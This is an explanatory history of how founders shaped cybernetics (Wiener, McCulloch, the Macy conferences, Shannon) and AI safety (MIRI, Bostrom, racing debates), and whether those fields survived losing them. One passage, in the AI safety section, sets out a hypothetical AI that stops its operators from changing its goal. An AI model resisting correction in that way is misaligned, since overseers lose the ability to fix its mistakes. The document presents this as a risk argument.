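# Founders and succession in cybernetics and AI safety

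## The two fields, their founders and the problem of succession

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948, and it attracted mathematicians, physiologists, engineers, psychiatrists and anthropologists. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It became an organised activity after 2000. Its central technical question, alignment, is how to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

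A handful of founders began each field by naming it, setting its first questions or gathering its first members. Histories of both fields give them a lot of credit, and it is not obvious how much they deserve. A founder effect is a feature of a field that it would probably lack if different people had started it. Succession risk is the chance that a field, a research centre or an agenda (a set of questions pursued together under a shared view of the problem) fails because nobody takes over its founder's work.

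### Cybernetics from 1943 to 1969

The beginnings of cybernetics are usually dated to two papers from 1943. In "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity", Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated a nerve cell as something that either fires or does not, so that its firing could stand for a true statement and a network of cells could carry out logical operations. According to The Open Notebook's annotated edition of Amanda Gefter's *The Man Who Tried to Redeem the World with Logic* (2016), a medical student named Jerome Lettvin introduced the two men when McCulloch was 42 and a respected scientist and Pitts was 18 and homeless. Pitts moved into McCulloch's house, and in 1943 Lettvin took Pitts to meet Wiener at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

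Wiener wrote the other paper, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. It grew out of a wartime attempt to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but the work led Wiener to explain purpose by feedback in both machines and animals.

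The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, then paid for ten invitation-only conferences between March 1946 and April 1953, nine in New York and the last in Princeton. McCulloch chaired all ten. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* lists 21 core members at the first meeting, among them Wiener, Pitts, the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson.

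Wiener's book *Cybernetics* came out in 1948. At the next meeting, in March 1949, the newcomer Heinz von Foerster proposed its title as a name for the series, which had already had several longer names. Wiener and von Neumann had stopped attending by March 1951.

Von Neumann died in 1957 and Wiener in March 1964. Pitts died on 14 May 1969, according to California State University, Long Beach's *Walter Pitts*, and McCulloch died that September. By then cybernetics had a research centre, which von Foerster had founded at the University of Illinois in 1958, and a national society, founded in 1964. The society had origins outside the Macy circle. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) traces it to a lunch club in Washington and to official fears that the Soviet Union was ahead in cybernetics.

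### AI safety since 2000

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI (2024), the founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he then called the Friendly AI problem.

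The turn was probably too gradual to date so exactly. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* quotes a tax filing giving the institute's mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, wording the institute used from 2000 to 2006. Yudkowsky published "Creating Friendly AI" in June 2001, so he seems to have been writing about friendliness while the institute still wanted to develop AI quickly.

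In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much larger readership. In 2016 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a widely used AI textbook, led a group of academics in founding the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley.

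AI safety work then spread to AI companies and government, and Paul Christiano worked in both. From 2017 to 2021 he was at OpenAI, where he led the language model alignment team and helped design reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked for the American government's standards institute. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021, and the British and American governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023. MIRI has put policy and public communication ahead of research.

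### What a founder supplies

A founder may supply four things, which the histories tend to conflate. The first is a framing of the problem, which determines what counts as work on it. The second is personal ties, since early members often join because they know someone in the field. The third is money, or access to a patron who has it. The fourth is public credibility, which lets a student or a university take up an odd-looking subject without embarrassment.

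The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross arrived at a similar list in 2005 from case studies of intellectual movements. Muehlhauser (2014) summarises their four propositions in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview he conducted while running MIRI. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed with access to resources such as funding and jobs, with places where members can have sustained contact with recruits, and with a framing that addresses the concerns of people already in the field. Frickel and Gross offered these propositions as a starting point and did not base them on a comprehensive survey. The propositions don't require one person to supply all four conditions, either.

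No one person founded cybernetics. Wiener supplied the name and much of the framing, McCulloch held the meetings together, and the money came through two men whom few people now remember. The American Society for Cybernetics attributes the Macy Foundation's interest to Lawrence Frank, a former senior executive there, and his friend Frank Fremont-Smith. Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, an essay against what he calls the mythology of the subject, suggests that these two may have mattered most to setting up and sustaining the series. Wiener missed the 1942 meeting at which Rosenblueth first excited the group, did not help to arrange the conferences and skipped the last three. Whitaker presents this as one person's opinion, but the attendance record supports him on the conferences, which is a reason not to identify founders by their later fame.

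Roles in AI safety were similarly divided. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did much of the early framing, while the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were key funders. Russell brought the standing of an established computer scientist. Much later, in 2023, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio lent the field further standing with public statements, which MIRI considered pivotal in getting people to take the risk of extinction seriously.

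### How a field loses a founder

The simplest kind of loss is withdrawal, when the founder dies, retires, quarrels with colleagues or takes up something else. The founder's framing survives in print, and a patron may keep paying, but the invitations and introductions stop unless somebody else makes them. A founder can prepare a successor before retiring, but not before a sudden death.

Pessimism is a stranger case because the founder is still there but has stopped believing that the agenda can succeed, or succeed in time, and tells people so. MIRI's leaders did this in 2020, when they wrote that the research push they had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A founder's credibility, which once brought recruits to the agenda, may now drive them away. The founder may also be right, a complication that does not arise with a death. If so, the agenda's decline is a sensible response to evidence,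 and it would be odd to count it as a failure of succession.

A founder who loses backing is still willing to continue but lacks the money or institutional home to do so. Ties between people and the framing of the field can survive this loss for a while. In practice, the kinds of loss overlap. Von Foerster's laboratory at Illinois lost government funding in the early 1970s and he retired in 1976, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two on the laboratory.

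### Weber on charisma and its replacement

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of why groups built around one person have trouble outlasting that person. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) distinguishes three grounds on which people accept someone's right to command. Under legal authority, they obey rules, and they obey an official only within the limits of the office. Under traditional authority, they obey a person whom custom has placed over them. Under charismatic authority, they obey an individual because they believe he or she has exceptional gifts.

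Weber's definition requires only that followers believe in the leader's gifts, whether or not the leader really has them. He put Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, in the same class as prophets and war heroes, while allowing that Smith might have been a swindler. Because this authority depends on belief, it is fragile. It is likely to disappear if the leader goes a long time without success, and above all if the followers do not benefit. The organisation is also fragile, because a charismatic leader has disciples instead of officials, with no salaries, careers or fixed duties, and the group lives on gifts, among which Weber included the support of foundations.

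Weber thought that charismatic authority could exist in its pure form only at the beginning. Followers want the group to continue, and the leader's staff want it more, since they want secure positions and an ordinary family life. When the leader departs, the group needs a successor. Weber listed several ways of finding one: a search for someone with known signs, as with the Dalai Lama; an oracle or the drawing of lots; the leader's choice; the staff's choice; inheritance; and a ritual that transfers charisma, such as the ordination of a priest. Ritual can attach charisma to an office, so that a priest's authority no longer depends on his personal qualities.

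Besides a successor, the group needs a regular income, defined posts, and some training or test for newcomers. Weber called this whole change routinisation, and considered the move to everyday administration a more basic problem than choosing the next leader. In a research field, the equivalents would be degree programmes, salaried jobs, journals, and shared standards that let a stranger tell good work from bad without asking the founder.

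The comparison is limited because Weber was writing about command and obedience, and researchers do not usually obey one another. A proof is valid whoever wrote it. But trust in a person plausibly matters most for the many decisions in a young field that no proof can settle, such as which problem deserves attention, whom to invite, and whether to persist with work that has produced nothing yet.

### Ten people and one convenor

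Suppose that ten people work on a subject, and their only personal ties are between one of them, the convenor, and each of the other nine. Ten people form 45 pairs, and the 36 that do not include the convenor are connected only through the convenor. When the convenor leaves, nine capable people remain, but no two of them are in touch, so they are no longer a group.

Now suppose that the nine also form a ring, each in touch with two neighbours, which adds only nine links. When the convenor leaves, all 36 pairs stay connected because a message can still travel round the ring, though more slowly. The greatest distance between any two people rises from two steps to four, and the average from 1.75 to 2.5. The ring is not very robust. One more departure turns it into a chain of eight, which breaks in two if anybody except the two people at the ends then leaves.

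The convenor is equally busy in both cases and looks equally important to an outsider, but the links among everyone else differ. A founder's prominence is therefore poor evidence that the field depends on the founder, and a historian would learn more by asking who corresponded or published together without the founder's involvement. Connection is also only one of the four things a founder supplies. The Macy participants met face to face for years, yet Whitaker concludes that they never became a coherent body.

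### What would count as evidence

Nobody can directly observe how a field would have fared if its founder had stayed, so a claim that the field depended on its founder needs indirect evidence. The claim would be supported if the decline began after the founder left and occurred even where funding held steady, and if work close to the founder suffered more than similar work under other leaders. The strongest evidence would come from comparing many groups that lost a leader with similar groups that did not.

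Framing has to be tested differently, by asking whether people outside the founder's circle came to the same view of the problem. In AI safety, at least one outsider, the legal scholar Richard Posner, did. He discussed the dangers of advanced AI in a 2004 book, and MIRI later judged his analysis apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky and largely consistent with their basic points. This is some evidence against the idea that the worry itself was a founder effect, but it doesn't show whether the founders shaped the research that followed.

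Umpleby offers the most direct evidence for cybernetics. He reports that the few American university programmes in the subject usually closed when their founders retired or died. He knew the field first-hand, as a graduate of Illinois and a later president of the American Society for Cybernetics. The pattern is ambiguous, though, because a retirement is also when a university can most easily close a programme it never much wanted, and Umpleby himself says that established disciplines often see fields of this kind as a threat.

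There are three main rival explanations. The money may have run out, as it did for some American research in the early 1970s when Congress cut off government funds for work unrelated to a military mission. The field may have lacked an agreed technical core, which is Umpleby's explanation of why cybernetics never united. Or a competitor may have drawn away people and support. The obvious candidate is symbolic AI, which came out of computer science in the 1950s and which Pickering contrasts with the cybernetic picture of the brain.

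These explanations predict different things. If money was the cause, groups with the same patron should have failed even where the founder stayed. If the trouble was a missing core, the splits should have appeared while the founders were still active, as they did at the Macy conferences, where members were arguing in 1946, and still in 1950, over whether the brain is analogue or digital. If competition was to blame, even well-led groups should have lost recruits to the rival. None of this rules out a founder's influence altogether, since the patron may have been paying because of the founder.

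## How Wiener and McCulloch defined cybernetics and gathered its members

### From gunnery to purpose

Wiener came to cybernetics through wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. By 1940 an aeroplane flew at a sizeable fraction of a shell's speed, so gunners had to aim ahead of it. The simplest method was to extend its path in a straight line, but the pilot would probably start to dodge once the first shell had burst. His dodging was limited because too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the aircraft, the controls took time to act, and a frightened man tends to fall back on his training. Wiener (1948) explained in *Cybernetics* that these limits made it worth trying to predict a curved path from the plane's earlier positions.

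The problem involved a pilot in the target and usually a gunner at the sights, so Wiener and Bigelow needed a description of human action that would fit into the same mathematics as the machinery. They found one in feedback. A feedback controller measures the difference between the intended and actual motion and uses it as a new input. If a pointer is 8 degrees off target and the controller removes half of the error at each step, the error falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If the controller instead corrects by two and a half times the error, it overshoots, and the error goes from 8 to −12, then 18, then −27. Engineers knew this growing swing from ships' steering engines and called it hunting.

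Wiener thought that people pick up a pencil in much the same way. We decide to pick it up, and the nervous system keeps reducing the remaining distance without our consciously ordering each muscle to contract. If so, a fault in the feedback should produce a recognisable disorder, so Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshot when they reached for something and then swung back and forth uncontrollably. Rosenblueth replied at once that this was a well-known condition, called purpose tremor, which often accompanied injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Wiener took this as significant confirmation. It was a good guess by two men working on guns, but similar symptoms don't establish that the mechanisms are the same.

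In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement, however orderly, has no final condition. They divided purposeful behaviour into actions corrected along the way by signals from the goal and actions too fast to correct, such as a snake's strike at a frog. They also graded prediction by the number of paths involved. A cat running to where a mouse will be predicts only the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

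The three men's claim that one theory covers animals and machines depended on considering only what goes into an object and what comes out of it, and ignoring its internal structure. On this approach, it does not matter that animals are largely protein and machines largely metal. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and wrote that the methods for studying organisms and machines were similar "at present", which allowed that somebody might later find a difference in kind. Feedback was already an old idea in engineering. Pickering identifies the founding move as the decision to generalise it as far as it would go, and sees Rosenblueth's thinking in the decision not to separate machines, animals and people.

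Four years later, in the summer of 1947, Wiener and his colleagues named the field "cybernetics", from the Greek word for a steersman. They wanted the name to acknowledge the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors, the devices that keep an engine at a steady speed. The word "governor" comes from the same Greek root through Latin.

### The neuron as a logical unit

As an undergraduate, McCulloch told his philosophy teacher that he wanted to know what a number is, such that a man can know it, and what a man is, such that he can know a number. He trained in psychology and then medicine to find out how a brain could know anything. McCulloch recalled in *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics* that he was stuck on how to treat nervous activity that runs in a closed loop until he met Pitts, who had the necessary mathematics.

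Their formal neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of two, it fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". With a threshold of one, it computes "or". An input that blocks firing supplies "not". A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two inputs. The exceptions are "one or the other but not both" and its opposite. Three units together can compute the first of these if one computes "or", another computes "and", and the last fires when the "or" unit does and the "and" unit does not. With three inputs, a single unit can compute only 104 of the 256 possible rules, so most of them require a network.

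McCulloch summarised the result by comparing nets of formal neurons with the idealised computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing had described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Such a net can compute exactly the numbers that Turing's machine can compute with a finite tape. The loops also mattered to McCulloch for medical reasons, because a signal that keeps circulating after its cause has gone might explain the early stages of memory, or the pain that persists after an amputation.

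Wiener's feedback loop ran through the muscles and back through the senses, while many of McCulloch's loops stayed inside the brain. Wiener's signals were mostly continuous quantities, such as an angle of error, while McCulloch's neurons either fired or did not. More fundamentally, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had deliberately set aside the internal organisation of the things they studied, which McCulloch and Pitts wanted to describe.

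The digital computer brought the approaches together. When Pitts came to MIT in the autumn of 1943, Wiener showed him modern vacuum tubes and explained that engineers could use them to build his neural circuits. Wiener came to regard the fast computing machine as almost an ideal model of the problems in the nervous system. Von Neumann used the McCulloch and Pitts paper to teach the theory of digital computers. McCulloch was less attached to the analogy than some of his readers. He wrote that he and Pitts had made the formal neuron as impoverished as they could, and that real neurons can do much more.

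### Choosing the members

People entered cybernetics through people they knew. Rosenblueth presented the feedback work at the Macy Foundation's 1942 meeting, where McCulloch heard it. Wiener and von Neumann then called engineers, physiologists and mathematicians to a meeting in Princeton in the winter of 1943–44, where McCulloch first met von Neumann. According to Wiener, by the end of the meeting everyone saw that the different groups shared a substantial body of ideas and should work on a common vocabulary. McCulloch and Rosenblueth also pressed Fremont-Smith to hold a regular series of meetings.

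McCulloch chaired that series and had a fairly free hand in picking the group, with advice. He and Fremont-Smith agreed to allow no more than 25 people in the room, guests included, and to have at least two from each speciality, including mathematics, neurophysiology, psychology and engineering. The pairing meant that any speaker could count on at least one listener who knew the jargon, but it didn't help the rest of the group understand. McCulloch called the first five meetings intolerable. People interrupted one another mid-sentence to complain of obscurity, and some participants left in tears and never came back. Mead broke a tooth during an argument and did not notice until the meeting was over. The last five conferences were calmer, and the foundation published them.

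The conferences took their name from Wiener's book, on von Foerster's proposal, but their membership was broader than Wiener's idea of the subject. As McCulloch read the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener rejected the extension to social problems that Mead and Bateson wanted. McCulloch agreed that society presents cybernetic problems, but he thought the existing mathematics needed longer runs of uncorrupted data than anyone had. Mead and Bateson were still core members. This mixture is a strong candidate for a founder effect in early cybernetics, and the founder responsible is McCulloch, not Wiener. However, his influence is hard to separate from the patron's, because Fremont-Smith, who worked for a medical charity, helped set the rules. A committee of engineers with an engineering budget would probably have invited fewer psychiatrists.

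### Four traditions and no common foundation

Umpleby divides what came out of the original group into approximately four research traditions, and traces each to particular people.

| Founders | What their cybernetics became | Where it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Turing and von Neumann | Computer science, AI and robotics | Computing and AI societies |
| Wiener | Control systems, from thermostats to automated assembly lines | Electrical engineering |
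| McCulloch | The study of brain and mind, later second-order cybernetics, which counts the observer as part of the system | American Society for Cybernetics |
| Bateson and Mead | Work in anthropology, psychology and family therapy | American Society for Cybernetics and a group within the International Sociological Association |

The scheme is useful, but it simplifies the history. Turing published his account of the computing machine seven years before the papers that usually mark the start of cybernetics, so it is a stretch to call him a product of the field. McCulloch also fits awkwardly in his row. In 1969 his own examples of progress included electronic circuits that store sequences, and a computer simulation of part of the brainstem that he hoped to build into a roving robot for Mars. That work would fit the first row equally well. As a former president of the American Society for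 Cybernetics, Umpleby may have found it natural to connect McCulloch to the society's later interests.

The Bateson and Mead tradition did worse in anthropology, its home discipline, than the table implies. According to an essay in the *History of Anthropology Review*, cybernetics had fizzled out there by the 1970s. Umpleby also mentions groups that fit none of the table's rows, such as psychologists who followed William Powers in treating behaviour as a control system.

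Mead told the American Society for Cybernetics in 1968 that she and her colleagues had hoped for a common language for real interdisciplinary research, and that "the whole thing fragmented". Umpleby suspects that the field had never been unified. People stayed in their home disciplines and, in his judgment, never agreed on fundamentals. He draws on Eric Dent's dissertation, which identified eight ways cybernetics and the related systems sciences departed from older science, including circular causality, self-organisation and attention to the observer. Each subfield adopted its own combination of the eight, so the subfields had different questions and methods.

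This supports the rival explanation that cybernetics lacked a technical core, but it may also help explain why founders had so much influence. When researchers don't share a set of problems, a newcomer has to get problems from somebody, likely whoever runs the laboratory or issues the invitation. The missing core and the dependence on founders could therefore be the same weakness.

### Shannon's narrower theory

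Information theory is a good comparison because it appeared in the same year as Wiener's book and overlapped with it. Claude Shannon was a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories. His paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) extended earlier work on telegraph and telephone signals to account for noise and for the savings in transmission that are possible because some messages are more likely than others.

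His central measure is entropy. For a source that chooses among outcomes with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the outcomes and the unit is the bit. A rare outcome tells the receiver more than a common one, and the formula averages over how often each occurs. For a fair coin each probability is 0.5 and log₂ 0.5 is −1, so H = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The biased coin is less informative because the receiver could usually have guessed the result.

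No code that always recovers the biased coin's tosses exactly can average fewer than about 0.47 binary digits a toss. Reporting the tosses one at a time takes one digit each, but coding them in pairs takes fewer. One such code uses 0 for two heads (81% of pairs), 10 for heads then tails (9%), 110 for tails then heads (9%) and 111 for two tails (1%). The average pair then takes 1.29 digits, or 0.645 a toss. The best code for groups of three needs about 0.53 a toss, and longer groups can get arbitrarily close to the limit. A reader can check this by hand without taking a view on whether brains resemble machines.

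Shannon also showed that every communication channel has a capacity, a transmission rate above which some errors are unavoidable. Below that rate, sufficiently clever coding can make errors as rare as the user wishes, but it adds delay and complexity. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, compared the theory to the laws of thermodynamics because it showed engineers which schemes were impossible and kept them from trying to invent the equivalent of perpetual motion machines. He also wrote that engineers with a serious problem usually could not get the answer by applying the mathematics mechanically.

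Shannon and Wiener differed in temperament and ambition but reached some of the same mathematical results. Wiener wrote that the idea of measuring information had occurred at about the same time to himself, to Shannon and to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who was working on a different problem. Pierce credits Wiener with independently deriving the capacity of a noisy continuous channel. Shannon and Wiener disagreed, however, about what information was. According to the historian Ronald Kline, as summarised in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Shannon identified information with entropy, the range of possibilities from which a sender selects a message, while Wiener identified it with the message and treated entropy as the noise. In the formulas, the two definitions differ mainly by a minus sign, so an engineer could use either and get the same answer.

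By the mid-1950s researchers in psychology, linguistics and even birdsong were borrowing Shannon's vocabulary. According to Soni and Goodman's *A Mind at Play* (2017), the chairman of the engineers' professional group on information theory asked in 1955 whether its members should extend their interests to subjects such as management and biology. Shannon replied with "The Bandwagon" (1956), an editorial of under 600 words. He wrote that information theory's reputation had perhaps outgrown its accomplishments, and that its prosperity could collapse overnight once people noticed that a few exciting words do not solve every problem. He described the core of the theory as a branch of mathematics, and said that anyone who wanted to apply it to psychology or economics would have to slowly frame and test hypotheses. He thought that some of these applications would succeed, and asked his colleagues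 to publish fewer and better papers.

Soni and Goodman conclude that the editorial and others like it had the intended effect, although the testimony they cite is more about Shannon's mild manner than about what researchers did next. If they are right, information theory stayed narrow partly because of its founder. Shannon could easily have accepted the invitation to generalise, as Wiener had.

Still, other people were soon doing substantial work without Shannon, and a stranger could check it without asking him. Pierce lists several results from the first five years. Richard Hamming published a family of error-correcting codes in 1950, prompted by the errors that relay computers made rather than by Shannon's theory. S. O. Rice showed in the same year that errors could fall exponentially as codes grew longer, and in 1953 mathematicians began to supply more rigorous proofs of the basic theorems.

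### The part of Wiener's work that engineers kept

Wiener, like Shannon, wrote equations, so it would be wrong to conclude that he was a philosopher rather than a mathematician. Auerbach (2017), in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review of Kline's history, comes close to this conclusion when he argues that information theory outlasted cybernetics chiefly because it was a technical framework, while the legacy of cybernetics was not tied to any particular set of equations. Tracing what happened to Wiener's equations tests this argument better than comparing the two men's characters.

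While working on the gun predictor, Wiener and Bigelow found that an apparatus that followed smooth curves well oscillated easily on rough ones. The best design depended on the statistics of the signal, so they looked for the operation that minimized the average squared error. The same method separates a signal from noise. In the simplest case, an engineer takes one reading, the sum of a signal with variance 4 and unrelated noise with variance 1, both averaging zero. Estimating the signal as a times the reading gives an average squared error of 4(1 − a)² + a². The minimum is at a = 4/5, where the error is 0.8. Using the reading unchanged would give an error of 1. Wiener's theory extends this reasoning to find the best filter for signals that change over time.

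The filter theory remained useful after its first application failed, and people could use it without accepting Wiener's account of the cerebellum. Wiener reported that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building special equipment for curved prediction, but the government used the principles to smooth data, and the same type of equation appeared in other engineering problems. By the autumn of 1947, Wiener's former student Y. W. Lee was teaching the new methods of filter design to electrical engineers at MIT. In 1950 Shannon and his Bell Laboratories colleague Hendrik Bode published a simplified derivation because, as Pierce recalls, they wanted a form that they and many others could use more directly.

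Auerbach's explanation seems right about the kind of work that lasts, though it does not divide the two founders as neatly as he suggests. The theory needed intermediaries too. Readers called the wartime version the Yellow Peril, after its cover and its torturous mathematics, and even a correct result may not last if only its author can use it. Lee's role in spreading the theory shows that personal ties helped even here.

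### How far the field was one person's

The founders were modest about priority. Wiener said he was far from solely responsible for the ideas about computing machines that he had set down in 1940, and he acknowledged the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's earlier work on prediction. In 1961 he described *Cybernetics* as "an intensely personal book" that was never meant to survey the subject, so he did not intend it as the field's charter.

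McCulloch, who finished his recollections in the last months of his life, spread the credit much more widely. He began with Descartes, who had imagined threads in the nerves that closed a valve as a muscle contracted, then discussed Maxwell's governors and a 1930 paper by the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie on nervous excitation moving in closed circuits. He credited Bigelow with the decisive step, which was noticing that a pilot steering a plane needs to know the outcome of his last action, whatever physical form that information takes. McCulloch wrote that cybernetics was born with this insight. Bigelow disliked publicity and preferred to finish work before publishing it, which may be why his name is less familiar.

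Wiener had broken with McCulloch years earlier, so McCulloch may have had a motive to lengthen the list of sources. But he also praised Wiener's mathematics and said the historical introduction to *Cybernetics* matched his own experience of events. In both accounts, the central ideas came from a group.

Better evidence comes from Britain, where people reached similar ideas without Wiener's help. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published a theory of adaptive machines in 1940, three years before the American papers. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, considers it the first paper to bring the central concepts together. Ashby's machine has a few essential variables that must stay within limits, much as a body must keep its temperature steady. When one strays, the machine changes its other settings at random until the essential variables are back in range. Ashby called this a functional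 circuit, and recognised only later that it was feedback. In 1947 he built the Homeostat, four connected electrical units that searched in this way for a stable pattern of currents whenever something disturbed them.

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built his robot tortoises in 1948 and 1949. Each had a light sensor and wandered until its batteries ran low, then headed for a bright lamp above its hutch to recharge. Asaro considers the tortoises theoretically trivial, but they appeared on television and at the Festival of Britain, giving cybernetics a public image that owed little to Wiener's writing.

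Asaro counts at least three independent discoveries of the same set of concepts, by Ashby, Hermann Schmidt and Gerd Sommerhoff, so the idea of a self-correcting, goal-seeking machine probably didn't depend on Wiener. He did give the field its common name, and he probably inspired much of the public's interest in it in the United States. The British and American groups soon mixed, so their later work is weaker evidence of independence. The Ratio Club, a London discussion group that the physiologist John Bates founded in 1949, included Ashby, Walter and Turing. McCulloch was a guest at its first meeting, and many of its members visited the Macy conferences.

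The club also had something like a founder in Kenneth Craik, a psychologist who had described human memory as a constantly updated model of the world. According to McCulloch, its members once thought of naming themselves after him. Craik had died in an accident before the club existed, at 32 by McCulloch's reckoning.

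## How a few early thinkers set AI safety's questions and recruited its researchers

### A fixed goal, one chance and a race

AI safety started from the idea that a small team would create advanced AI by writing a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for a program that can improve its own design. The program would improve itself repeatedly until it was far more intelligent than any person, and then pursue whatever goal it had at the start. The Singularity Institute expected many parts of the seed to be faulty, but thought the AI would find and replace them as it improved.

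A faulty goal was different, because an agent judges any proposed change by the goal it already has. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips might expect to make a million if it keeps that goal and a thousand if its operators give it a more sensible one, so it has a reason to stop them. Once it can stop them, nobody can correct the mistake, so the designers have one chance to get the goal right.

If the first superintelligence will control the future, and a careless team might build it, then a careful team has a reason to join the race. Suppose the careful team would get the goal right half the time and its rivals one time in ten. If the careful team has a 20% chance of finishing first, its entry raises the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 18%. But if its entry makes every team hurry, and this halves their success rates, the chance falls to 9%, and the careful team would do better to stay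 out. The case for racing depends on how rivals respond, which is hard to know in advance.

The idea of runaway self-improvement predates both founders' work. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published an influential essay in 1993 on how people might survive one. Yudkowsky contributed the seed AI, the demand that its designers make it friendly before it starts improving itself, and the plan to build it before anyone else did. Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser and the wider idea of an existential risk, a disaster from which humanity could never recover. In 2002 he pointed out that trial and error does not work against such disasters, which is the general form of the argument about having a single chance. This division of credit is rough, since Yudkowsky has described moving towards Bostrom's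 view around 2003, and Bostrom often credits his discussions with Yudkowsky.

People who were there still disagree about how literally MIRI meant to build the system itself. In the comments on *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective on alignment by the researcher Richard Ngo, Wei Dai wrote that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps one philosopher. Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. Dai cited a plan from about 2013, which he could not remember MIRI clearly retracting, and something a former employee had told him. Both are thin evidence for 2016. Dai added that by then MIRI was moving towards an AI for one limited task. Ngo also argued that the plan would at least do little damage if the team got stuck on its first step, which was to understand how agents work.

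### Dai's list of harmful founder effects

Dai knows this history well, and he is also an interested party. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with him, introduces him as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency and for long-standing contributions to AI safety and decision theory. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, blames Yudkowsky's influence for three beliefs that he considers harmful and still common in the field:

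- The main plan is to race to build a Friendly AI before somebody builds an unfriendly one.
- Metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true, is a solved problem. Researchers can put off the question of values but must solve decision theory, which makes it the field's most important open philosophical problem.
- Academic philosophers are not very good at their jobs, but the problems are not really that hard, so alignment researchers can solve the necessary ones while they build the AI.

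Dai says he argued against racing from the beginning. He was less firm about the other two beliefs, partly because he benefited from them. He already had ideas about decision theory, and the community thought the subject was vital. He also notes that Yudkowsky himself is now trying hard to change the racing plan.

One alignment researcher strongly disagreed with nearly all of this, replying that the field does need to race, in the sense of working as fast as possible rather than beating other people. The researcher argued that such a race is compatible with a ban on unfriendly AI, and that the final solution has to be technical because a ban only buys time. Another participant answered that even if a friendly AI must come before an unfriendly one, building it need not be the main plan or deserve more resources than persuading others to stop. In this participant's view, OpenAI made the same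 mistake when it drifted from ensuring that AI benefits everyone to being the company that builds it. The researcher's defence of racing also fits the early institute badly, because the institute kept its research closed and did not trust anyone else to build superintelligence.

It is harder to say whether racing is still a founder effect. One reply to Dai suggests that some AI company leaders still hold the idea and that it feeds the present race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post, describes the physicist Max Tegmark's division of the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race at all. If Dai is right about where the first camp got its plan, the plan's founder no longer supports it. But companies also race for customers and investment, and a company whose managers had never heard of Yudkowsky would have the same incentive.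 His influence is easier to see in the justification that a safety-minded group had better reach superintelligence first.

In *What just happened*, Ngo makes a related charge that the alignment community set out to advance alignment faster than AI's general capabilities but did the opposite. A commenter offered a less damning explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance and that telling people superintelligence matters was bound to make some of them want to build it. If so, the founders may not have had a better option, other than keeping quiet.

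The critic who defended racing argued that academics had lacked the right tools for philosophy's old problems, and that theoretical computer science finally makes those problems tractable. This critic also thought metaethics and decision theory should not be separated, because a theory of agents has to cover both values and choices. A sceptic objected that a formal version of an ethical problem can leave out whatever made people care about it. Others accepted that the problems are hard but thought academic philosophy was too slow to help. They expected that teaching philosophy to alignment researchers would be easier than getting established philosophers to change subject.

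Dai compares an AI company without professional philosophers to a company building a fusion reactor with engineers and no physicists. The only professional philosopher he knew of at an AI company was Amanda Askell at Anthropic. He missed at least Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about decision theory and has also worked there. Yudkowsky may not be responsible for the impatience with philosophy, since many scientists and engineers share it, as one reply to Dai points out.

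### Decision theory as a test case

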